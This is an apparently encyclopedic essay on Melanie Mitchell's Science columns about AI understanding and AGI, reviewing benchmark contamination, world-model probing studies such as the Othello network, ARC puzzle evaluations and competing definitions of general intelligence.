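# Melanie Mitchell's Science essays on AI understanding and artificial general intelligence

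## Melanie Mitchell's columns in Science and how she thinks AI should be tested

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research center in New Mexico. She studies how people and machines form abstract concepts and draw analogies. Between July 2023 and July 2025 she wrote seven commentaries on artificial intelligence for the journal *Science*. In one, she asked whether AI systems understand the world. In another, she asked what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI with the breadth of human intelligence. Researchers were still arguing over both questions at the end of 2026.

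Mitchell recalled in a Quanta Magazine podcast interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), that she read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in college and decided that this was what she wanted to do with her life. Hofstadter became her doctoral adviser at the University of Michigan. Her 1990 thesis, listed in her *Curriculum Vitae*, presented Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters. It answers questions such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" Three decades later, she was giving language models the same kind of puzzle.

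Mitchell reached general readers with her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. By then, her journalism already covered the themes of her *Science* essays. Her list of *Essays and Book Reviews* includes two New York Times pieces, one from 2018 on AI and "the barrier of meaning" and one from 2019 arguing that nobody should be scared of superintelligent AI.

*Science* published Mitchell's columns as signed commentary under the label Expert Voices. They report no new experiments, so each is only as strong as the research she cites. The first, in July 2023, was about how to tell how smart AI systems are. She followed the essays on understanding and on AGI with columns on the Turing test, the metaphors people use for AI, models that reason step by step, and chatbots that lie. In her newsletter, Mitchell called the last of these, from July 2025, her final column for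 the series.

In her November essay, *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, Mitchell (2023) doubted that language models have anything like the mental models people use to predict, plan and imagine alternatives. She accepted that a small network had built a usable model of a board game from lists of moves, but saw a very large gap between that and a model of the real world.

Four months later, in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) argued that AGI has no agreed meaning, even though companies and governments base large decisions on it. She traced the fear of a runaway superintelligence to the view that intelligence is the pursuit of a fixed goal. She wrote that people who study human and animal minds instead see intelligence as a mixture of abilities that depends on body, culture and surroundings.

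### Language models and benchmarks

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are typically words or parts of words. In training, the network receives the opening of a passage that people have already written, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token, so the error is far larger when that probability was tiny than when it was moderate. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens.

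The model uses the same process to write text. As Mitchell explains in an entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it computes the probabilities of possible next tokens and picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Companies usually train the network further so that it answers questions and carries out tasks. Next-token training does not explicitly teach grammar, physics or human motives. A model learns about them at that stage only because doing so helps it predict text, which is why researchers disagree about how much it has learned.

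Researchers mostly use benchmarks to test what AI systems can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for scoring and comparing AI systems. It needs a task (such as answering multiple-choice questions in law), a dataset of items and a metric such as the percentage correct. A score of 90% measures how well a model did on those items. Nearly all of Mitchell's objections are to inferring from such a score that the model can reason about law. In a remark quoted in Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, she pointed out that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from beating them at the ability.

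### Three ways a score can mislead

By mid-2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, were saying that machines smarter than people might be close. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored highly on the bar exam, the standard graduate-school entrance test and several high-school Advanced Placement tests. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) agreed that such results would be extraordinary in a human. But when people take exams, examiners assume that they haven't already seen the questions and answers, and that anyone who gets a question right could also answer a close variant. Mitchell argued that neither assumption yet holds for AI.

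Data contamination breaks the first of them. If test questions, or near copies, are in the training data, a model can score well from something like memory. OpenAI had searched GPT-4's training data for matching strings of text, but this method misses lightly reworded questions. Critics found that GPT-4 did substantially better on coding problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones. Mitchell called this a strong indication that the older problems had been in the training data. It is good evidence if the newer problems were no harder, but comparing results by date can't establish that on its own.

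Robustness is continued success when a problem changes in ways that should not matter. A Wharton professor had given ChatGPT an A+ on a question from his final exam. Mitchell wrote a new question on the same concept in different words, and ChatGPT's answer was incoherent. She also tried a variant of a physical-reasoning test that Microsoft researchers had offered as evidence of general intelligence in GPT-4, and GPT-4 failed it badly. Each of these results comes from a single trial, and later in the same column Mitchell quotes researchers who warn against drawing conclusions from anecdotes. That warning applies to failures as much as successes.

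Her best-known example is of a shortcut, an unintended pattern in the data that lets a system answer correctly without the ability being tested. An image classifier that had learned to identify malignant skin tumors relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because photographs of harmless tumors usually didn't. Another system matched human scores on a reasoning benchmark in which, by accident, answers containing the word "not" were more often correct. The evidence on shortcuts is firmer than the evidence on robustness because researchers identified the cue itself.

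Mitchell chose a dispute over "theory of mind", the ability to grasp what other people believe, as a model of how to test AI. One researcher had given GPT-4 forty tests that psychologists use with children. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label, but cannot see inside. GPT-4 correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate, and it solved nearly all the other tests. A second group then systematically varied the tests and concluded that GPT-4 and similar models were relying on shallow rules of thumb.

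All these cases concern AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and we can't judge the models of late 2026 by ChatGPT's mistake on one exam question. But this type of failure has persisted. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Mitchell describes a 2025 study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, yet every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

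### From three problems to six principles

In December 2025 Mitchell gave an invited lecture, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. According to its abstract, AI systems had exceeded human scores on many benchmarks of humanlike ability but still struggled, in ways humans don't, with real tasks that require the same abilities. She blamed this partly on neglect of experimental method and proposed borrowing from researchers who study babies and animals, who also cannot take test results at face value. The psychologist Michael Frank had made the same comparison earlier, and she cited him in the 2023 column.

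The written version of the lecture, Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, keeps contamination, robustness and shortcuts and adds to them. One addition is "approximate retrieval", in which a model pieces an answer together from similar questions it has seen. Another is construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Her advice comes down to six principles:

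1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in the thing you are testing.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, your own included, and run control experiments that could expose another explanation.
3. Vary the test items to check robustness and generalization.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind the answers.
5. Distinguish performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, what it is able to do.
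6. Analyze failures, and welcome negative results.

Mitchell illustrates control experiments with Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognize playing cards. Skeptics suspected that his trainer was signaling to him, but Hans performed just as well with the trainer away, and an official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they did not know and, in another test, blocked the horse's view of the questioner's face. A horse that could calculate would still have answered correctly, but Hans failed both tests. He had been watching for small, involuntary changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. Pfungst could not fully suppress them in his own face even when he tried.

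Ordinary questioning could not separate the two explanations, however many sums Hans got right, because both predict the same taps. The same problem arises in testing AI. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell described a system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still do the task when researchers gave it the questions without the diagrams, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

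Controls can mislead too, so Mitchell wants other groups to repeat the work. In 2007 psychologists reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that babies preferred whichever puppet appeared with the bouncing. The first team objected in 2015 that the new scenes had obscured what the climber was trying to do. A replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell considers such exchanges common in psychology but rare in AI.

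Mitchell applied the advice about variation in experiments with Martha Lewis. An earlier paper had found that GPT-3 matched or beat people at several kinds of analogy, including Copycat-style letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell set the same puzzles in made-up alphabets, with either some letters out of order or symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

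A stricter trial, on models from 2026, uses ARC, a set of puzzles with colored grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took 400 of these puzzles and asked for five other uses of the same rule:

- write a program that carries it out;
- judge which of five new pairs obey it;
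- invent a fresh example;
- repair a faulty one;
- work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The three proprietary models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored 84–89% on the ordinary test. The five models tested scored between 21% and 58% when a puzzle counted only if the model managed all five further uses.

Arithmetic explains some of that fall, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of five tasks would pass all five only 59% of the time. It does not explain everything, because Beger and colleagues found that models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. Results also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in the first run and 188 in the second, but only 146 in both. On 50 new puzzles, which could not have been in any model's training data, the share with all five uses correct dropped to between 1% and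 8%. The new puzzles were probably also harder, so contamination alone cannot explain the drop. The team ran most models at low reasoning effort, and newer models have since overtaken all five models tested.

### Is the standard too human?

The main reply to Mitchell is that she expects machines to succeed in the way humans do. In a comment in *Nature*, summarized in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that existing systems already count as generally intelligent once the comparison is fair and free of "anthropocentric biases". This reply has force because people also use rules of thumb, memorize, and get confused by odd wording, and nobody concludes that they lack intelligence. If a machine reliably solves a problem in a way no person would, calling its method a shortcut assumes that the human method is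 the proper one.

Others reject judging AI by human standards without reaching that conclusion. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, call for tests designed for AI from the start. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an August 2026 article in *Science* that criticizes how a focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes the debate about AGI.

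Mitchell's principles are more accommodating to AI systems than her critics might expect. She credits the horse Clever Hans with a real talent for reading faces, and testers can ask how a system works without requiring it to work as people do. The distinction between performance and competence is partly meant to keep testers from underestimating their subjects. Jean Piaget saw that young babies fail to search for hidden objects and concluded that they do not know the objects still exist. Later psychologists argued that the babies know this but cannot yet remember or coordinate the search. Mitchell gives AI the same benefit of the doubt when a model states a puzzle's rule correctly but gets the answer wrong because it misreads the size of the grid.

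Her scoring is less accommodating, because the ARC experiments judge answers against one designated rule even though a small set of examples can fit several. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that a pair they label as faulty may obey another rule that explains the examples equally well, so a model that found such a rule would lose marks. The five uses are also based on what one would expect of a person who had learned the rule. Mitchell defends this approach on practical grounds, arguing that predicting how a system will behave in a world arranged around human concepts requires knowing whether it shares them. That justifies measuring how models differ from people, but it does not show that every difference is a defect.

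How an AI system reaches a result matters less when people can check the result. In 2026 an AI system solved the unit distance problem, an open geometry question from Paul Erdős, by combining two areas of mathematics in a new way. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she considers this kind of combination creative, though she wanted to know how many wrong paths the machine had tried. A proof is valid regardless of how the machine found it, but most work can't be checked this way. Mitchell's example is radiology, where Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would take over within five years. AI systems later beat doctors on benchmarks, yet ten years after his prediction there was a shortage of radiologists. The shortage is fair evidence that a score on one isolated task is a poor predictor of how well AI will do a whole job, though it is not a good measure of how well the systems read scans.

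## Whether language models understand the world: the 2023 essay

*AI's challenge of understanding the world* opens with a Tesla driver whose car kept braking hard at one spot for no apparent reason. Then he noticed a roadside billboard showing a sheriff holding up a stop sign. The car's vision system had treated the pictured sign as real.

Mitchell uses the story to explain what she means by understanding. Cognitive scientists hold that people have mental models of the physical and social world that represent what causes events, not just which events tend to occur together. A driver with such a model can predict what braking will do, plan for an unfamiliar situation, and imagine what would have happened if she hadn't stopped in time. People also have models of themselves, which help them explain their own decisions.

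Nobody programs models like these into an LLM, and Mitchell pointed to failures one would expect from a system without them. LLMs were unreliable on problems far from their training data, made up answers, and were vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them. She concluded that current AI systems "seem to be lacking" rich internal models of the world. Inferring this from failures is the weakest step in her argument, because a system can have a good model and still fail to use it. The car's vision system was not a language model, so the car story illustrates the problem but isn't evidence about LLMs.

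### The case that good prediction requires a world model

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued the opposite in a conversation that NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates to the day after GPT-4's launch. He said that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that learns to predict it accurately learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of people and their lives. Mitchell quotes this passage but leaves out an important step in his argument. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he grants that the network may seem to learn only statistical correlations, but says that to compress them really well, it learns "some representation of the process that produced the text."

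The better a model predicts a text, the smaller the file that text can be compressed into. If the model gave a token the probability p before seeing it, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 1/2 and ten bits when p is 1/1,024. You could shorten a long table of eclipse dates a little by using patterns in the calendar, but a program that computes the orbits of the Earth and Moon could replace the whole table and also give dates that aren't in it. What people write depends on what has happened to them, what they believe and what they want, so by the same reasoning, the best compression of their text would include a model of all that.

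In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever called accurate prediction the way to "operationalize" understanding, or make it measurable. In *Ilya Sutskever*, he disputed Patel's suggestion that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it.

His argument explains how a network could acquire a world model without being explicitly trained to build one. But it applies to very good compression, and a real network may reduce its errors by learning many small regularities without ever finding the process behind them. Experiments are needed to determine which of these happens.

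### The Othello experiment

Mitchell drew evidence from a study of the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on the game in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color, so a single move can change many squares.

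A simulator produced 20 million training games of random legal moves. The network had eight layers, and its input was only lists of tokens such as F5 and F6. There were 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (Mitchell's essay gives 64, but the four central squares start out full). Nothing in the input identified the tokens as squares or indicated that there were two players or that discs changed color. On games not used in training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and only 0.01% afterward. Li and colleagues then trained a network without any of the games that begin with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. This network's error rate was still only 0.02%, so it could not simply have been memorizing games.

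To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a given piece of information out of a network's internal activity. Each probe had to say whether a square was black, white or empty. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activity, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network itself. The lowest error rates for any layer were:

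| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| After training on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| After training on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's activity. They changed it until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 that can't. Measured against the altered boards, the predictions without the edits contained an average of 2.68 wrong or missing moves for the first group and 2.59 for the second. With the edits, those averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The network was using its record of the board to choose moves, even for boards that could not have appeared in its training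 games.

Mitchell accepted this as "a fascinating proof of principle." It refutes the view that training on token sequences can only produce correlations among tokens. But she saw a "chasm" between this and Sutskever's claim about the real world and its people. She argued that even for Othello, a humanlike model would do much more than record the board. It would include the rules, support reasoning about strategy, cope with moves unlike those in training, adapt to new versions of the game, and help the system explain its choices.

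Such a small network could not be expected to meet some of these requirements. It was trained on random legal moves, which did not reward strategy, and with only 60 tokens it cannot name a square on a larger board or explain itself in English. It did handle unfamiliar openings and impossible positions. Mitchell's larger objection still holds, because results from a board with 64 squares and one fixed set of rules show little about how well a network can model a world without those limits.

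### Rules of thumb inside the network

In February 2025 Mitchell returned to the question in two newsletter posts. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she noted that "world model" has no agreed definition and borrowed a scale from Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT. For the solar system, the scale runs from a table of memorized answers, through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets), to a simulator. An orrery shows where the planets will be, but only a simulator can work out what would happen to Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell thought LLMs' ability to track who is doing what in a story might count as an orrery. She knew of little evidence that LLMs have detailed simulators, the kind of model her essay had described in people.

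In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell recalls that the Othello result did not impress her at first, because a nonlinear probe could compute the board from a compressed list of moves even if the network did not represent the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues changed her mind with *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They used the same network but had linear probes label each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Whether a disc is black depends on both whose it is and which color that player has, and a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, can't capture that combination. With the new labels, the linear probes were 99.5% accurate. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the finding and failed.

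In mid-2024 a group of student researchers found that the network worked out the board using many separate rules, each covering a small area. One neuron stood for the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to "yours." Some rules were unreliable and some contradicted each other, but together they almost always gave the right board. Mitchell compared this to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions. She concluded that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in LLMs.

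How much this counts against the network depends on what a world model is for. A large collection of local rules is enough to answer questions about the current board, but not to carry over to a ten-by-ten board. Mitchell thinks that people, too, probably use a mixture of rules of thumb and abstract models, and she suspects that limited memory and energy force us to abstract. Quanta Magazine makes the related point that an LLM can store an enormous number of such rules, so it can do a lot with them.

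### A faithful map and a lost driver

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed where Sutskever's argument can fail. They considered worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They proved that a model recovers such a world, meaning it generates all the sequences the world allows and no others, if and only if it always gets the set of legal next tokens right. But a model that is nearly always right may have learned very little about the world. In one of their examples, players drop discs into seven columns until each holds 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

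They then trained networks on driving directions through Manhattan. The pickup and drop-off points came from real taxi rides, but the researchers computed the routes, using shortest paths for some networks and random walks for another. All the networks chose legal turns nearly 100% of the time, and the one trained on shortest paths found the shortest route on 97% of new trips. But two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same continuations. On a test of whether the networks treated such routes alike, where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-path network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network scored 0.50.

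The weakness showed when the shortest-path network had to handle detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. At 10%, it fell to 6%. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and needed flyovers to connect them.

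The same tests support the essay's main evidence. The Othello network trained on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games did badly. Vafa and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on puzzles about seating three people. It solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it accepted the same further statements after two descriptions that allowed the same seatings.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk taxi network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity whether the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activity, in effect moving the taxi to a different intersection next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the correct turn from the new position in most trials.

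The network made illegal turns because it sometimes lost track of its location on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. After many moves, with the destination still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for another can take over. The network then makes a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

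This weakens the essay's inference from failures, because this network failed despite having a faithful map. The finding doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest paths or slightly varied ones, in which Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections to the same standard. With both taxi routes and Othello, networks learned much more about their world from random exploration than from purposeful behavior. Human writing is purposeful, which might be a problem for Sutskever's argument, but it is also far more varied than taxi routes, and these experiments can't show which difference matters more.

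### Right answers from the wrong rules

A correct answer can also mislead, by suggesting an understanding that isn't there. Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC grid puzzles in groups that each test one concept, such as inside and outside. The researchers asked three reasoning models (language models that write out intermediate steps before answering) for both the finished grid and the rule they had used.

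With the grids in text form, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the 480 puzzles at its best setting, against 73% for people. But about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The figure was about 19% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. In one puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the numbers for the least frequent colors, sort them, and pick the second smallest. This rule fit the examples and gave the right answer, but it would be useless if someone numbered the colors differently.

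The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People stated the intended rule for about 74% of their correct answers, or about 91% of those with a classifiable rule. People also saw pictures while the models read numbers, so people given numbers might have found some of the same odd rules as the models. When the models were given pictures too, their accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. The best version of o3 solved 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%.

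Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, to test how consistent models are. They tested only open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to run. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.21% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%, so on about 70% of puzzles it got some grids right and others wrong. It did far better on puzzles about the center of a grid (83.27%) than on those about counting (33.30%).

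In some of these errors, the model may have inferred the right rule but made a mistake in applying it. The team trained a tiny network on these puzzles alone. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten grids in only 2% of the puzzles, but this rose to 58.3% when it had 24 examples of each. The puzzles are therefore hard partly because they require learning from very few examples, which is the ability ARC is meant to measure.

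Stronger models show a similar inconsistency. In their later PotARCin tests, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had succeeded at all five further uses of the rule, and gave it ten new versions of each. For 15 of the 20 puzzles, the model failed at least one new version. These results support the essay's claim that LLMs don't generalize reliably.

But Mondorf and colleagues also found abstraction inside the models. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after it had read a puzzle's examples. The activity was more similar for puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, than for puzzles that needed different ones in 73.4% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The figure was still 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model was therefore grouping puzzles by the operation they needed, and not just by how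 they looked, which is hard to explain as mere memorization. Unlike Li and colleagues in their Othello work, the team didn't edit this activity, so it is unclear whether the model uses the grouping to find its answers.

### The results of late 2026

The essay's doubts about how LLMs handle unfamiliar situations have held up worst. ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the ARC puzzles, launched in March 2026. At launch, people could solve all of its environments and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. These scores don't show what rules the models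 used, but they make it much harder to argue that LLMs can't adapt to new environments.

Mathematics provides an even stronger case. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach, and Anthropic's Claude did much of the work. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No training text contained a proof for Claude to retrieve, so it reasoned successfully about a problem that nobody had solved.

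Sutskever's claim was about what next-token prediction alone would teach, so the proof does not settle the argument with him. Developers now also train models in other ways, and Lean provides an exact check on the models' work. Mitchell's essay had left open whether LLMs would need additions such as reinforcement learning (training by reward) or symbolic methods, and the combination of further training and Lean looks more like those additions than like prediction alone. The proof also provides no evidence about whether LLMs have models of physical events or other people, which was the essay's main concern.

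Language models now answer everyday questions very well, but still not fully consistently. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. This supports Mitchell's complaint about reliability, though the gap is far smaller than the failures she described in 2023. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The exam includes only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the top five models' 14% failure rate under the stricter scoring is not their failure rate in ordinary use.

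## What artificial general intelligence means: the 2024 essay

Whether models like these have general intelligence depends on what the term means. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell argued that its meaning is still unsettled. Her history of the idea starts with two failed predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work that people can within twenty years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as predicting that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke" and have a fight. Instead, AI systems remained narrow for decades. Speech recognition software, for example, could transcribe a question but not answer it.

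The term AGI is slightly older than Mitchell says. She dates it to the early 2000s, when some researchers wanted to return to the field's original goal. According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain. Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, independently came up with the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) credits the book's title and a conference series running since 2006 with spreading the term among researchers.

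Simon and Minsky had both included physical work. Researchers then found that folding laundry is much harder for a machine than winning at chess, and Mitchell writes that they therefore narrowed the definition to "cognitive tasks." Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind cofounder, defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do." OpenAI's definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Mitchell interprets "most" as excluding physical jobs.

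The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another, so the company that built it could truthfully say either that it had built AGI or that it hadn't. For example, a system that did every mental task about as well as an average adult, but acted only when someone gave it a task, would be AGI under Hassabis's definition because it could do what people can do. It wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition, because it wouldn't be highly autonomous or outperform the people who do each job for a living.

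### Intelligence as success at goals

Mitchell traces much of the talk about AGI to a particular view of intelligence, in which a single agent tries to get as much as possible of some reward. Her main example is Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turned this into a formula. An agent takes actions, and after each one its environment sends back an observation and a number, the reward, that indicates how well things are going. The agent's intelligence is

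Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
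- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. A perfect result in the complex environment therefore adds about as much as a result of 0.001 in the simple one. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

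The formula gives a low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level. Its V for chess is very high, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it would get a little reward in almost every environment.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. The formula makes the idea precise, but it doesn't rank agents neutrally, because the score also depends on the programming language that K assumes. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages. But each bit halves the weight, so even a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.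 *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) notes that the right choice of language can make any agent score as optimal.

Mitchell's other example, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), proposes more boldly that the abilities we associate with intelligence all arise in the service of maximizing reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognize good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. The paper's best evidence is AlphaZero, a program rewarded only for winning, which worked out openings, tactics and endgames in Go that earlier researchers had tried to build in one at a time. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and extending this result to all of intelligence is a conjecture.

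### Does the study of human minds refute this?

Mitchell contrasts this optimization view with the views of people who study human and animal minds. Most cognitive scientists, she writes, would reject the idea that intelligence is a quantity on a single scale that someone could turn up at will. They see it as a mixture of general and specialized abilities, mostly adapted to a particular evolutionary niche. Many doubt that a machine without a body could capture the "cognitive" part in isolation, because human thinking draws on physical and emotional experience. People also rely on their culture, and Mitchell thinks that understanding and learning from others probably contributes more to a person's success than individual "optimization power." Our goals, too, come from both innate needs and the society around us.

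Mitchell's point about bodies and culture is a weaker objection to the optimization view than it seems. Silver and colleagues count everything outside the decision-making part of an agent as its environment, including its own body. Legg and Hutter likewise treat culture as part of the environment. On this view, a child who learns to cook from her grandmother is an agent learning from an environment that includes her grandmother. Psychological findings about people also can't show that machines need the same support. Language models have no bodies but learned from an enormous record of human culture, which fits Mitchell's point about culture much better than her point about bodies.

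*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues, in reply to Silver and colleagues, that intelligence has to balance conflicting objectives and that a single number represents them poorly. Silver and colleagues had argued that one reward can combine several objectives by weighting them. If safety has a weight of 10 and speed a weight of 1, ten units of extra speed make up for one unit of lost safety. This works only for goals that someone is willing to trade at some rate. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) therefore asks exactly which conditions goals must meet before a single reward can express them.

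Mitchell also objects that people don't spend their lives optimizing a fixed goal. That is true, but Legg and Hutter don't require a fixed goal. Their agent always seeks reward, though what earns it varies by environment. The fixed goal she has in mind comes from the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paper clips.

Mitchell's point about the single scale is her most damaging. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they argue that any way of listing and weighting all those goals and environments is arbitrary. For any model that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, someone could build another that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. They add that people, too, succeed only in a narrow range of environments,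 since almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky.

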